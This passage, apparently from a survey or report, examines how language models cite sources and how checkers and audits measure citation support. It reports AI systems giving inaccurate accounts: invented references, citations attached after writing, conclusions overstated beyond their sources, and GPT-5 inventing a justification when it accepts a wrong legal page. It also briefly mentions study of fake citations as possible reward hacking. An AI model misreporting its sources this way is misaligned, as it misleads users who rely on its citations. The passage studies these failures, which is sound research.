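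A low weight shows only that the model would probably have written the statement without the document. The model may have ignored the document, or it may have used it without needing it. SelfCite's reward has the same limitation. Most chatbot users also can't calculate these weights, because doing so requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed piece of text, as well as dozens of extra runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the computation, for example by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first, at some loss of accuracy.

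Anyone who can edit the documents can try a cruder version by deleting the supporting passage and asking again. In a small example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), one piece of evidence stated that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum and another that she was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers deleted her birthplace, one system still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the sentence about the museum, while a second replied that the evidence did not give her birthplace. Across four kinds of edits that changed the meaning of the evidence, the second system responded correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 64% for the first.

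### What happens inside a model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the computation that produces a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If copying the values at some point in the network changes whether the model cites, that point plays a part in citing. The researchers measured this by comparing how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

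They found no single component that determines whether the model cites. The process involves many parts of the network and begins by matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result affects how the model processes "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at that one word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

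The researchers could also change how often the model cited sources while barely affecting its answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations in their test cases. Weakening a set of components to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of accuracy.

This suggests that whether the model cites a document depends partly on a shallow cue, whether the document and the question mention the same thing. It doesn't show that any particular citation was unfaithful. Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, mostly with a single short document at a time. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't tell how much answering and citing overlap. Using memory isn't necessarily a bad sign either. *FACTUM* (2026) examined the feed-forward networks, the parts of a model that mainly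 apply stored knowledge, and found that strong activity there helped models cite correctly.

### What search logs can rule out

Outsiders can't inspect commercial models in this way, but search logs can show which pages a system opened and which results it received. A document that the model did not receive while answering can't be the source of a sentence, unless the model learned its content in training.

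Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that one of the seven systems they tested, GPT Luna 5.6 with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it had at most the text returned with the search results. That text may contain the relevant fact, so an unopened page can still be the true source, but the model could not have seen qualifications that appeared only in the full page. Singha Roy and colleagues report that this limited reading contributes to claims more definite than the cited documents justify, and that working with the full documents can reduce the problem.

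Researchers can also use logs to find sources that an answer leaves out. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They traced a "non-trivial fraction" of the claims to pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. A filter that checks only the cited pages would delete these claims even though the search had returned support for them. Claims that matched none of the results, and so probably came from memory, were often inaccurate.

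### Sources found after writing

Some systems add citations only after the answer is finished, as in the ALCE test where ChatGPT wrote from memory. RARR, an early system of this kind, also edits sentences that conflict with the evidence it finds. Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way unfaithful by design, because the system looks for a source only after the sentence is written.

Such citations can still be useful for checking. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, each with a list of correct citations. In the table, "correctness" combines precision and recall against that list, and "coverage" is the share of the listed citations that appear in the response. The figures are for the basic retrieval version of each approach, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

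| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Adding citations after writing the answer gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. The gap on FEVER was wider with more elaborate systems. The one that cited while writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, while the one that cited afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage.

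Two expert annotators from a university library also judged a sample of responses. They found that the sources supported every claim in 78% of responses when citations were added afterwards, compared with 69% when the model cited as it wrote. Invented citations and citations from outside the collection were common with both approaches, at 37% and 41%. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most. The model was so small that its error rates are a poor guide to those of current commercial systems, and none of these measures tests whether the model used the source it cited.

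### Matching an answer to the training data

If a model wrote a sentence from memory, the sentence came from somewhere in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches this data for the wording of an answer. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

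The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those with the least common wording, which favours long stretches and unusual words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and excerpts from the same document.
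5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer as a whole.

The tool can search the training documents for exact matches in about 4.5 seconds per answer because its index lists the text from every starting point in sorted order, like a dictionary. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found training documents with those exact words. The user could then open a document, and often the original web page, to judge the claim.

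Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents either as causes of the answer or as citations that support it. A match shows only that a document and the answer share some wording. Thousands of pages may contain the same phrase, and the model might still have written it if any one of them had been left out of its training data. A page can also contain the phrase but dispute the claim.

The absence of a match proves just as little, because a model can reword what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name interrupted the matching text, so in longer snippets only short, common fragments still matched, and the true source no longer ranked first.

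Influence functions come closer to measuring where a sentence came from, because they estimate how much each training example affected an output. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Worledge and colleagues note that even where such methods are feasible, they can identify training text unrelated to the statement's content. Such text may have influenced the model, but it would be useless as a citation.

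### When support is enough

For a user who wants to remove unsourced content, it is usually enough that the cited source supports the sentence. If a reliable document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the reader can rely on the sentence whether the model copied it or remembered it. A filter that also deleted sentences with correct but unfaithful citations would remove more text without making the rest any better supported.

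Users sometimes need to know which sources an answer came from as well as which sources support it. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a legal document written by a model. The lawyer needs supporting sources to confirm that the document complies with local law, and also needs to know which earlier documents it borrows from. A developer who wants to correct a wrong answer needs to find the text that caused the error, which a search for supporting sources may miss.

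Wallat and colleagues argue that faithful citations are also important in medicine and law, where documents are complex and it can be hard to check whether they support a claim. A doctor who can't easily tell whether a long clinical report supports a recommendation may assume from the citation that the model based its answer on the report. If the model wrote the recommendation from memory and added the citation afterwards, the doctor's trust is misplaced even if the recommendation is right.

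## How a claim is checked against its cited source

Before comparing a claim with a source, a checker, whether a person or a program, has to split the answer into claims, make each one readable on its own, work out which citation belongs to it and obtain the source. The methods for these steps vary between studies, so two checkers can reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence and document.

### Splitting the answer into claims

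In the Marrowick example, the supported half of sentence B passes only if the checker splits the sentence in two. *WebCiteS* (2024), which studies summaries of Chinese web searches, uses one model to split sentences into smaller claims and another to check each claim.

Splitting also introduces errors, since a model can lose a condition or cut a claim in the wrong place. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps whole sentences when checking research reports, and a sentence fails if any part of it fails. Singha Roy and colleagues, who extract only a report's main conclusions, warn the extracting model that keeping just the assertive half of a hedged statement is "the worst possible error". If a report states that a treatment works in adults but not in children, and the extracted claim is that the treatment works, the checker will attribute the extraction's overstatement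 to the report.

Some sentences need no source. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, had people label the statements in 1,200 cited answers by where their content came from. Retrieved documents accounted for 87.0%. Another 9.3% followed from earlier statements in the answer, such as "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories", and 0.6% repeated the user's question. The remaining 3.1% came from model memory or served as transitions. *CiteEval* scores citations only for the first group, because no retrieved document could be cited for the rest. Someone who wants unsourced text removed would probably keep a calculation from sourced figures, which is as reliable as the figures, but remove a fact that came from model memory.

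### Making each claim readable on its own

Checkers restore a sentence's missing context in different ways. Xu and colleagues give the model every statement in the answer at once, and Huang and colleagues have their model read the whole report before it judges a sentence.

Other systems rewrite the claim before checking it. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) turns "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" into "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". The shorter version is easier to look for in a document, but it no longer says that Smith et al. found the result. If their paper only mentions the 30% figure while discussing another team's study, the rewritten claim still passes even though the original sentence is wrong.

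### Deciding which citation covers which sentence

Suppose an answer contains this invented passage: "Marrowick lowered the limit in March 2023. It put up 140 new signs. Injuries fell by 18% within a year [1]." ALCE would treat the first two sentences as uncited and give each a recall of 0. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because language models often use one reference for several related statements. A rule that deletes uncited sentences would remove the first two sentences under ALCE's method but none under the second method.

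The broader reading can also count against an answer. If the writer meant "[1]" to cover only the injuries, the checker will look for the signs in a document that wasn't cited for them.

Methods also differ in how they check a sentence with several citations. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) judges all the cited text together, as ALCE does, but gives a score of 0.5 for partial support. Onweller and colleagues judge each source separately, so two documents that support a sentence only in combination both fail.

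### Finding and reading the source

A checker should catch a fabricated reference as soon as it looks for the document. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Searching a case database can catch most errors of this kind (Verma, 2026, *Is this Citation on Point?*).

Asking a language model whether a reference is valid is a poor substitute for searching for it. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were valid. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing, even though the models could search online. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 88% of the valid ones.

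A database search works only if the database covers the field. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a nonexistent source from one missing from its databases. The researchers sent the 31,980 unconfirmed references to a language model with web search. They counted a real work cited with the wrong year as real, but a real title cited with another work's authors as fabricated.

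The checker may find the cited document but be unable to open it. Onweller and colleagues' link test gives 0 to any page that returns an error, times out or blocks access, so a paywalled journal article scores the same as a dead link. Haan adds an "uncertain" verdict for claims the checker has too little information to judge. The difference between these approaches matters to users who prefer peer-reviewed sources, because many of those sources are behind paywalls.

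The result of a check also depends on how much text the checker reads. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters when they judge whether it is relevant. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that reading only the beginning of a passage can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Their software reads the whole text in overlapping sections, so support anywhere in it counts. Haan objects to checking claims against the abstracts of scientific papers because abstracts often leave out the conditions and limitations of a finding, and a claim that ignores them may then pass.

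### Comparing the claim with the text

Three kinds of program compare a claim with its cited source. The first is an entailment model, which takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. ALCE uses an entailment model to calculate its scores. The best model that *WebCiteS* tested predicted with 82.3% accuracy which sources human annotators had cited.

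Some checkers are small models trained only for this task. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic factual errors. Models trained on these examples learn to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. The largest version has only 770 million parameters, yet it matched GPT-4's accuracy at the time for about 1/400 of the cost.

The third option is to use a general-purpose language model as a judge. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the judge the claim and the text of the cited page. The judge checks whether the page contains the same facts, numbers and dates, and answers 1 or 0 with a reason. In one test, the claim described a Taylor series, a way of approximating mathematical functions, as a finite sum. The claim fails even though the cited page is relevant, because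 that page, from a calculus textbook, describes the series as an infinite sum.

All three kinds of checker make two types of error. They pass some claims that the source doesn't support (false acceptances) and fail some that it does support (false rejections). The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it fails. Many papers instead use "false positive", which can mean either error. Leung and colleagues use it for a bad citation that the judge accepts, while Verma uses it for a good citation that the model flags.

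*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) provides an early measure of checker accuracy. It combines seven datasets, with half the claims supported by their sources and half not. Results are given as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, on which random guessing would get about 50%. A GPT-3.5 model that Li, Yue and colleagues trained for the task scored 77.7% on data similar to its training examples and 81.9% on other data. GPT-4, which had no such training, scored slightly lower. Most models scored around 60% or less on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions. When GPT-4 answered without reasoning first, it wrongly accepted the claim as supported in 32.8% of all ExpertQA examples, or about two-thirds of the unsupported ones.

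Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. In about 66% of them, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to make an inference that a person would make. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page and the model had seen only an excerpt.

Newer results show how much a verdict depends on the strictness of the checker. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled:

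| Checker | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B (small dedicated model) | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS (evaluation software) | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI (entailment model) | 75% | 3% |

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers from research agents. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. They attribute most of that difference to strict checkers rejecting good citations.

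Three of the checkers also produce a continuous score. These three were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, and differed mainly in how high a score they required to count a claim as supported. Of the citations that one checker flagged in the agents' answers, another accepted 60% to 80%. A percentage of unsupported claims therefore means little unless the study names its checker, and it can't be compared directly with a percentage from another study.

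Leung and colleagues tested eight more recent judges on a long report about 25 topics, with errors deliberately added to about 60% of its claims. Only 18.4% of the 624 pairs of claims and citations had factual support, according to human-reviewed labels. F1 for recognizing support ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the differences were too small to establish that any judge was better. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B.

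The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration. They were worse at recognizing good citations: GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of them, the lowest rate, and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47%, the highest. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the judges are too strict.

That conclusion depends on how many of the claims are supported. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 94 supported claims and 71 unsupported ones, so more than 40% of what it accepted was wrong. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 61 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones. If an answer had 100 claims, 80 of them supported, and the judges made errors at the same rates, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 15 supported claims and accept 3 unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B would accept almost no unsupported claims but reject about 38 supported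 ones. The stricter judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is therefore useful for a badly sourced text but would remove nearly half the supported claims from a well-sourced one.

### The right case and the wrong page

Verma tested whether models can detect a citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, assumed they were correct, and altered some of them. In an easy alteration, an unrelated case replaced the cited one. In a harder one, the replacement was another case cited earlier in the same opinion. In the hardest, only the page number changed. The models received the passage of legal text and the content of the cited page or case, and had to decide whether the citation supported the passage.

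All fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easy alterations and 74% to 93% of the substitutions from the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

A database search would not catch these errors, because the case is real and the citation is correctly formatted. The checker has to understand what the lawyer is claiming and decide whether the cited page establishes it. Other pages of the same case can look like support, because they tend to discuss the same dispute in the same vocabulary. In one example, Verma took a citation to page 364 of a 1993 decision about Donald Trump's casinos and changed the page number to 371. The passage containing the citation quoted the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", but page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5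 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar.

About two-thirds of GPT-5's missed errors came with an invented explanation of this kind. A user who reads the judge's reason without opening the page would be misled. Of the wrong pages GPT-5 accepted for passages with a quotation, 92% did not contain the quoted words, so an ordinary text search would have caught these errors.

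Verma then told the models, in a stricter prompt, to check quotations and judge the specific page instead of its general topic. The table gives the results for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages accepted | Good citations rejected | Wrong pages accepted, strict prompt | Good citations rejected, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.9% | 22.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 40.2% | 13.1% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
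| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 11.0% | 32.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.7% | 7.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 4.1% | 48.5% | 5.1% |

The stricter prompt reduced false acceptances for every model but increased false rejections. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected very few good citations under either prompt, though it still accepted almost half of the wrong pages. These figures may slightly overstate the models' errors, because some of the altered pages could support the claim by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the experiment's labels in 84% to 88% of the cases they reviewed.

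Onweller and colleagues found a similar gap on the open web. Most links from leading models worked and led to relevant pages, but a much smaller share of the cited facts passed the check.

### Partial support and human disagreement

A yes-or-no verdict is hardest to give when the source supports most of a claim. Haan's example of partial support is a claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in the risk of cardiovascular disease, where the cited source reports reductions of "up to 50% in some studies". A claim that coffee cures cancer counts as unsupported where the cited source describes inconclusive evidence of a lower risk. Both claims exaggerate a cautious source, and the boundary between the two categories isn't obvious.

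People also disagree about such cases. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 systems. GPT-4o and the judges chose the same label 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch, and 72% when the judges edited labels supplied by a model. Most disagreements involved partial support. A second person and a different model then reviewed disputed cases, and both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge. Some of the errors that studies attribute to automatic checkers may therefore be mistakes in the human labels.

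Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields, and secretly included claims whose correct verdict was already known. The specialists got only 60.8% of these right. They had to consult the wider literature, which is harder than comparing a sentence with one document. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers. They were much better at deciding between two arguments than at finding all the evidence themselves.

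Xu and colleagues object to judging citations with a yes-or-no question. An entailment model is given only the sentence and the cited text, so a citation that supports the sentence gets full credit even when the system had retrieved a much better source. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film, although a physics book would be more credible. They also object that a partly supporting citation, like the one on sentence B, may get no credit even if the system retrieved nothing better.

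Xu and colleagues' alternative, CiteEval-Auto, rates the citations for each statement from 1 to 5, based on the question, the full answer and all the retrieved documents. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for an entailment model. Part of the improvement comes from using a stronger model, since GPT-4o reached 0.61 with a simpler scale of full, partial and no support. CiteEval-Auto also had an advantage because the human raters followed guidelines based on Xu and colleagues' principles.

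A rating describes a citation more usefully than a yes or no. But a program that deletes text still needs a minimum acceptable rating, so someone must still decide how strict it should be.

### Conclusions that overstate the evidence

A misleading conclusion can pass even a perfect check against its cited source. Huang and colleagues point out that the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Eswaran and colleagues reviewed answers by hand and identified seven types of error that automatic fact checks did not reliably detect.

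Singha Roy and colleagues study one such failure, which they call smoothing. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, and some of that evidence supports at least part of it, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. Their measure, SmoothScore, works as follows:

1. A model extracts the main conclusions of a research report, typically four to eight, and keeps their qualifications.
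2. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches every document cited in the report for evidence in favour. A "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. Another step groups the evidence by topic, so that findings about the same part of the conclusion appear together.
4. A judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially overstated, and 4 or more means that it is severely overstated.

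One report concluded that generating images as a series of tokens looked more promising than the diffusion method behind Stable Diffusion. Two of its cited papers support this. One reports that people preferred images from its token-based model, Emu3, to those from SDXL, a diffusion model. But a table in the same paper shows SDXL ahead on an automatic test, and a third cited paper presents evidence that the advantage holds only under certain conditions. A checker that compared the conclusion with only the favourable passage would accept the conclusion.

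Splitting a claim into smaller parts can hide an unsupported conclusion. Another report stated that three techniques, used together, would allow very large models to run without a matching increase in delay. The cited sources show that each technique can improve efficiency in some settings, but none of them tests the combination. If the statement were split into one claim per technique, all three could pass the check even though the sources do not support the conclusion about using them together.

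Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports from seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. The table gives each system's lowest and highest share across the datasets.

| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
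| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every dataset. Gemini Deep Research did worst by a wide margin. It also cited the most documents, between 31 and 49 per report on average, which gave the skeptic agent more places to find a qualification. That may explain some of the result, but probably not much, because reports from the same system did not score noticeably worse when they cited more documents.

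The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and chose the same score 58% of the time, while the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. The scores were nearly always within one point of each other, but of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, that person scored only 62% as 3 or more. The large differences between systems are more reliable than any single figure.

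Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, an even smaller share than GPT Luna 5.6. To test how much this limited reading matters, Singha Roy and colleagues had both systems rewrite their reports. Giving GPT Luna 5.6 the full text of its sources reduced the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 23%, and telling it to match its claims to the evidence reduced the share to 26%. With both changes, the share fell to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rewritten reports often kept the same main conclusion but added the missing limitations, which deleting sentences alone could not have done.

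## What audits of AI search and research tools have found

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was an early audit of AI search engines. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that these tools often fail to cite accurately and sometimes attribute claims to irrelevant or nonexistent sources. Journalists and researchers have since audited newer products, from chatbots that answer questions about the news to research agents that write long reports. Their estimates of how much text lacks support range from about one claim in nine to more than nine in ten, partly because they counted different things.

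### Questions about the news

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the news article an excerpt came from. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, making 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

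The researchers judged the answers by hand and found more than 60% of them incorrect. Perplexity answered 37% of its queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, but it expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, answered more queries correctly than their free equivalents but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer when they should have declined.

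Across 200 prompts, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. It often invented a URL even when it had identified the article correctly, so a filter that removes every claim with a dead link would also remove some correct answers. Other tools linked to copies of an article on Yahoo News or AOL. These copies contain the right text, but a user who accepts only the original publisher would reject them.

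The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger test with more typical questions about current affairs. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The study's best-known figure, 45%, is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind, including missing context and opinion presented as fact. In a press release, the EBU (2025) put the figure for Gemini at 76%, more than double that of the other assistants, and blamed this largely on poor sourcing.

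The EBU reports improvements since an earlier BBC study but warns that the results aren't directly comparable, because many more publishers took part in the later study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries, with links to sources, that appear above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the Overviews into small claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its Overview cited.

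Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. For example, one Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower, because the researchers did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Live information also caused false alarms. An Overview might give the correct current temperature, but the weather page would show a different number when the researchers' software saved it hours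 or days later. For this reason, only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health.

The test was lenient in other respects. A claim passed if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, even in vaguer terms, and the median Overview cited eight pages. In a sample of Overviews, the software missed about 17% of the facts when splitting the text into claims, so those facts were never checked. The verdicts seem reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100.

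Although only 11% of the claims were unsupported, 58.1% of the Overviews that the researchers could check contained at least one unsupported claim. Deleting these claims would remove one or two of the 13 claims in an average Overview, whereas rejecting every Overview that contained one would discard more than half of the Overviews.

SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, reported that between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources. These figures are high partly because a single unsupported statement can make a long response fail, so they don't mean that most individual statements were unsupported.

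### Long reports with many sources

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited nine public tools (four AI search engines and five research agents) by asking each one 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about public debates, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135.

GPT-5 split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source the tool had listed, including those the statement did not cite. This separates statements that cite the wrong source, although another listed source supports them, from statements that no listed source supports. "Citation accuracy" in the table is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, a form of citation precision. The last column covers only statements that GPT-5 classified as relevant to the question.

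| Tool | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as ranging from 40% to 80%. The lower end seems to come from Gemini, whose accuracy is 40.3% in their text but 50.3% in their table. GPT-5 with ordinary web search falls below the range. The other three search engines, from You.com, Bing and Perplexity, scored between 40% and 68%.

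Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile. If almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of its accurate citations must have been attached to statements that GPT-5 classified as irrelevant. That category was meant for introductions and remarks such as "That's a great question!", but GPT-5 put more than three-quarters of Perplexity's statements in it. Perplexity also averaged only about six citations per report. The 97.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of a Perplexity report a user would have to delete.

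GPT-5's verdicts on whether sources supported claims had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts in a sample of 100, which the researchers call moderate agreement. The researchers also excluded the roughly 15% of web addresses whose pages they could not read. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5 Deep Research and the other agents.

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues from the accounting firm PwC published a comparison of models rather than finished products. They gave 14 models web search and had them write cited reports on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table gives the results for the eleven leading models.

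| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
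| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The other three models, all open, produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions. Between 24% and 51% of their citations passed the fact check.

Even when leading models cite a relevant page with a working link, the page often doesn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks, but fewer than half of its citations passed the fact check. Removing claims with dead links would leave almost all of this unsupported text in place.

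The judge, which was also a language model, may have caused some of the failures. Onweller and colleagues report a limit of 5,000 characters per page only for the relevance check. If the limit also applied to the fact check, the true scores would be higher. The judge also had to fail any claim it was uncertain about.

The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often it was wrong. If it had erred as often as GPT-5.4-mini did when Leung and colleagues tested that model as a judge, GPT-5.4's score of 48% would correspond to a true share of about 50%. If it had been as strict as GPT-OSS-120B, another judge they tested, the true share would be about 90%.

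### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research leads to better citations by varying how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
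| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
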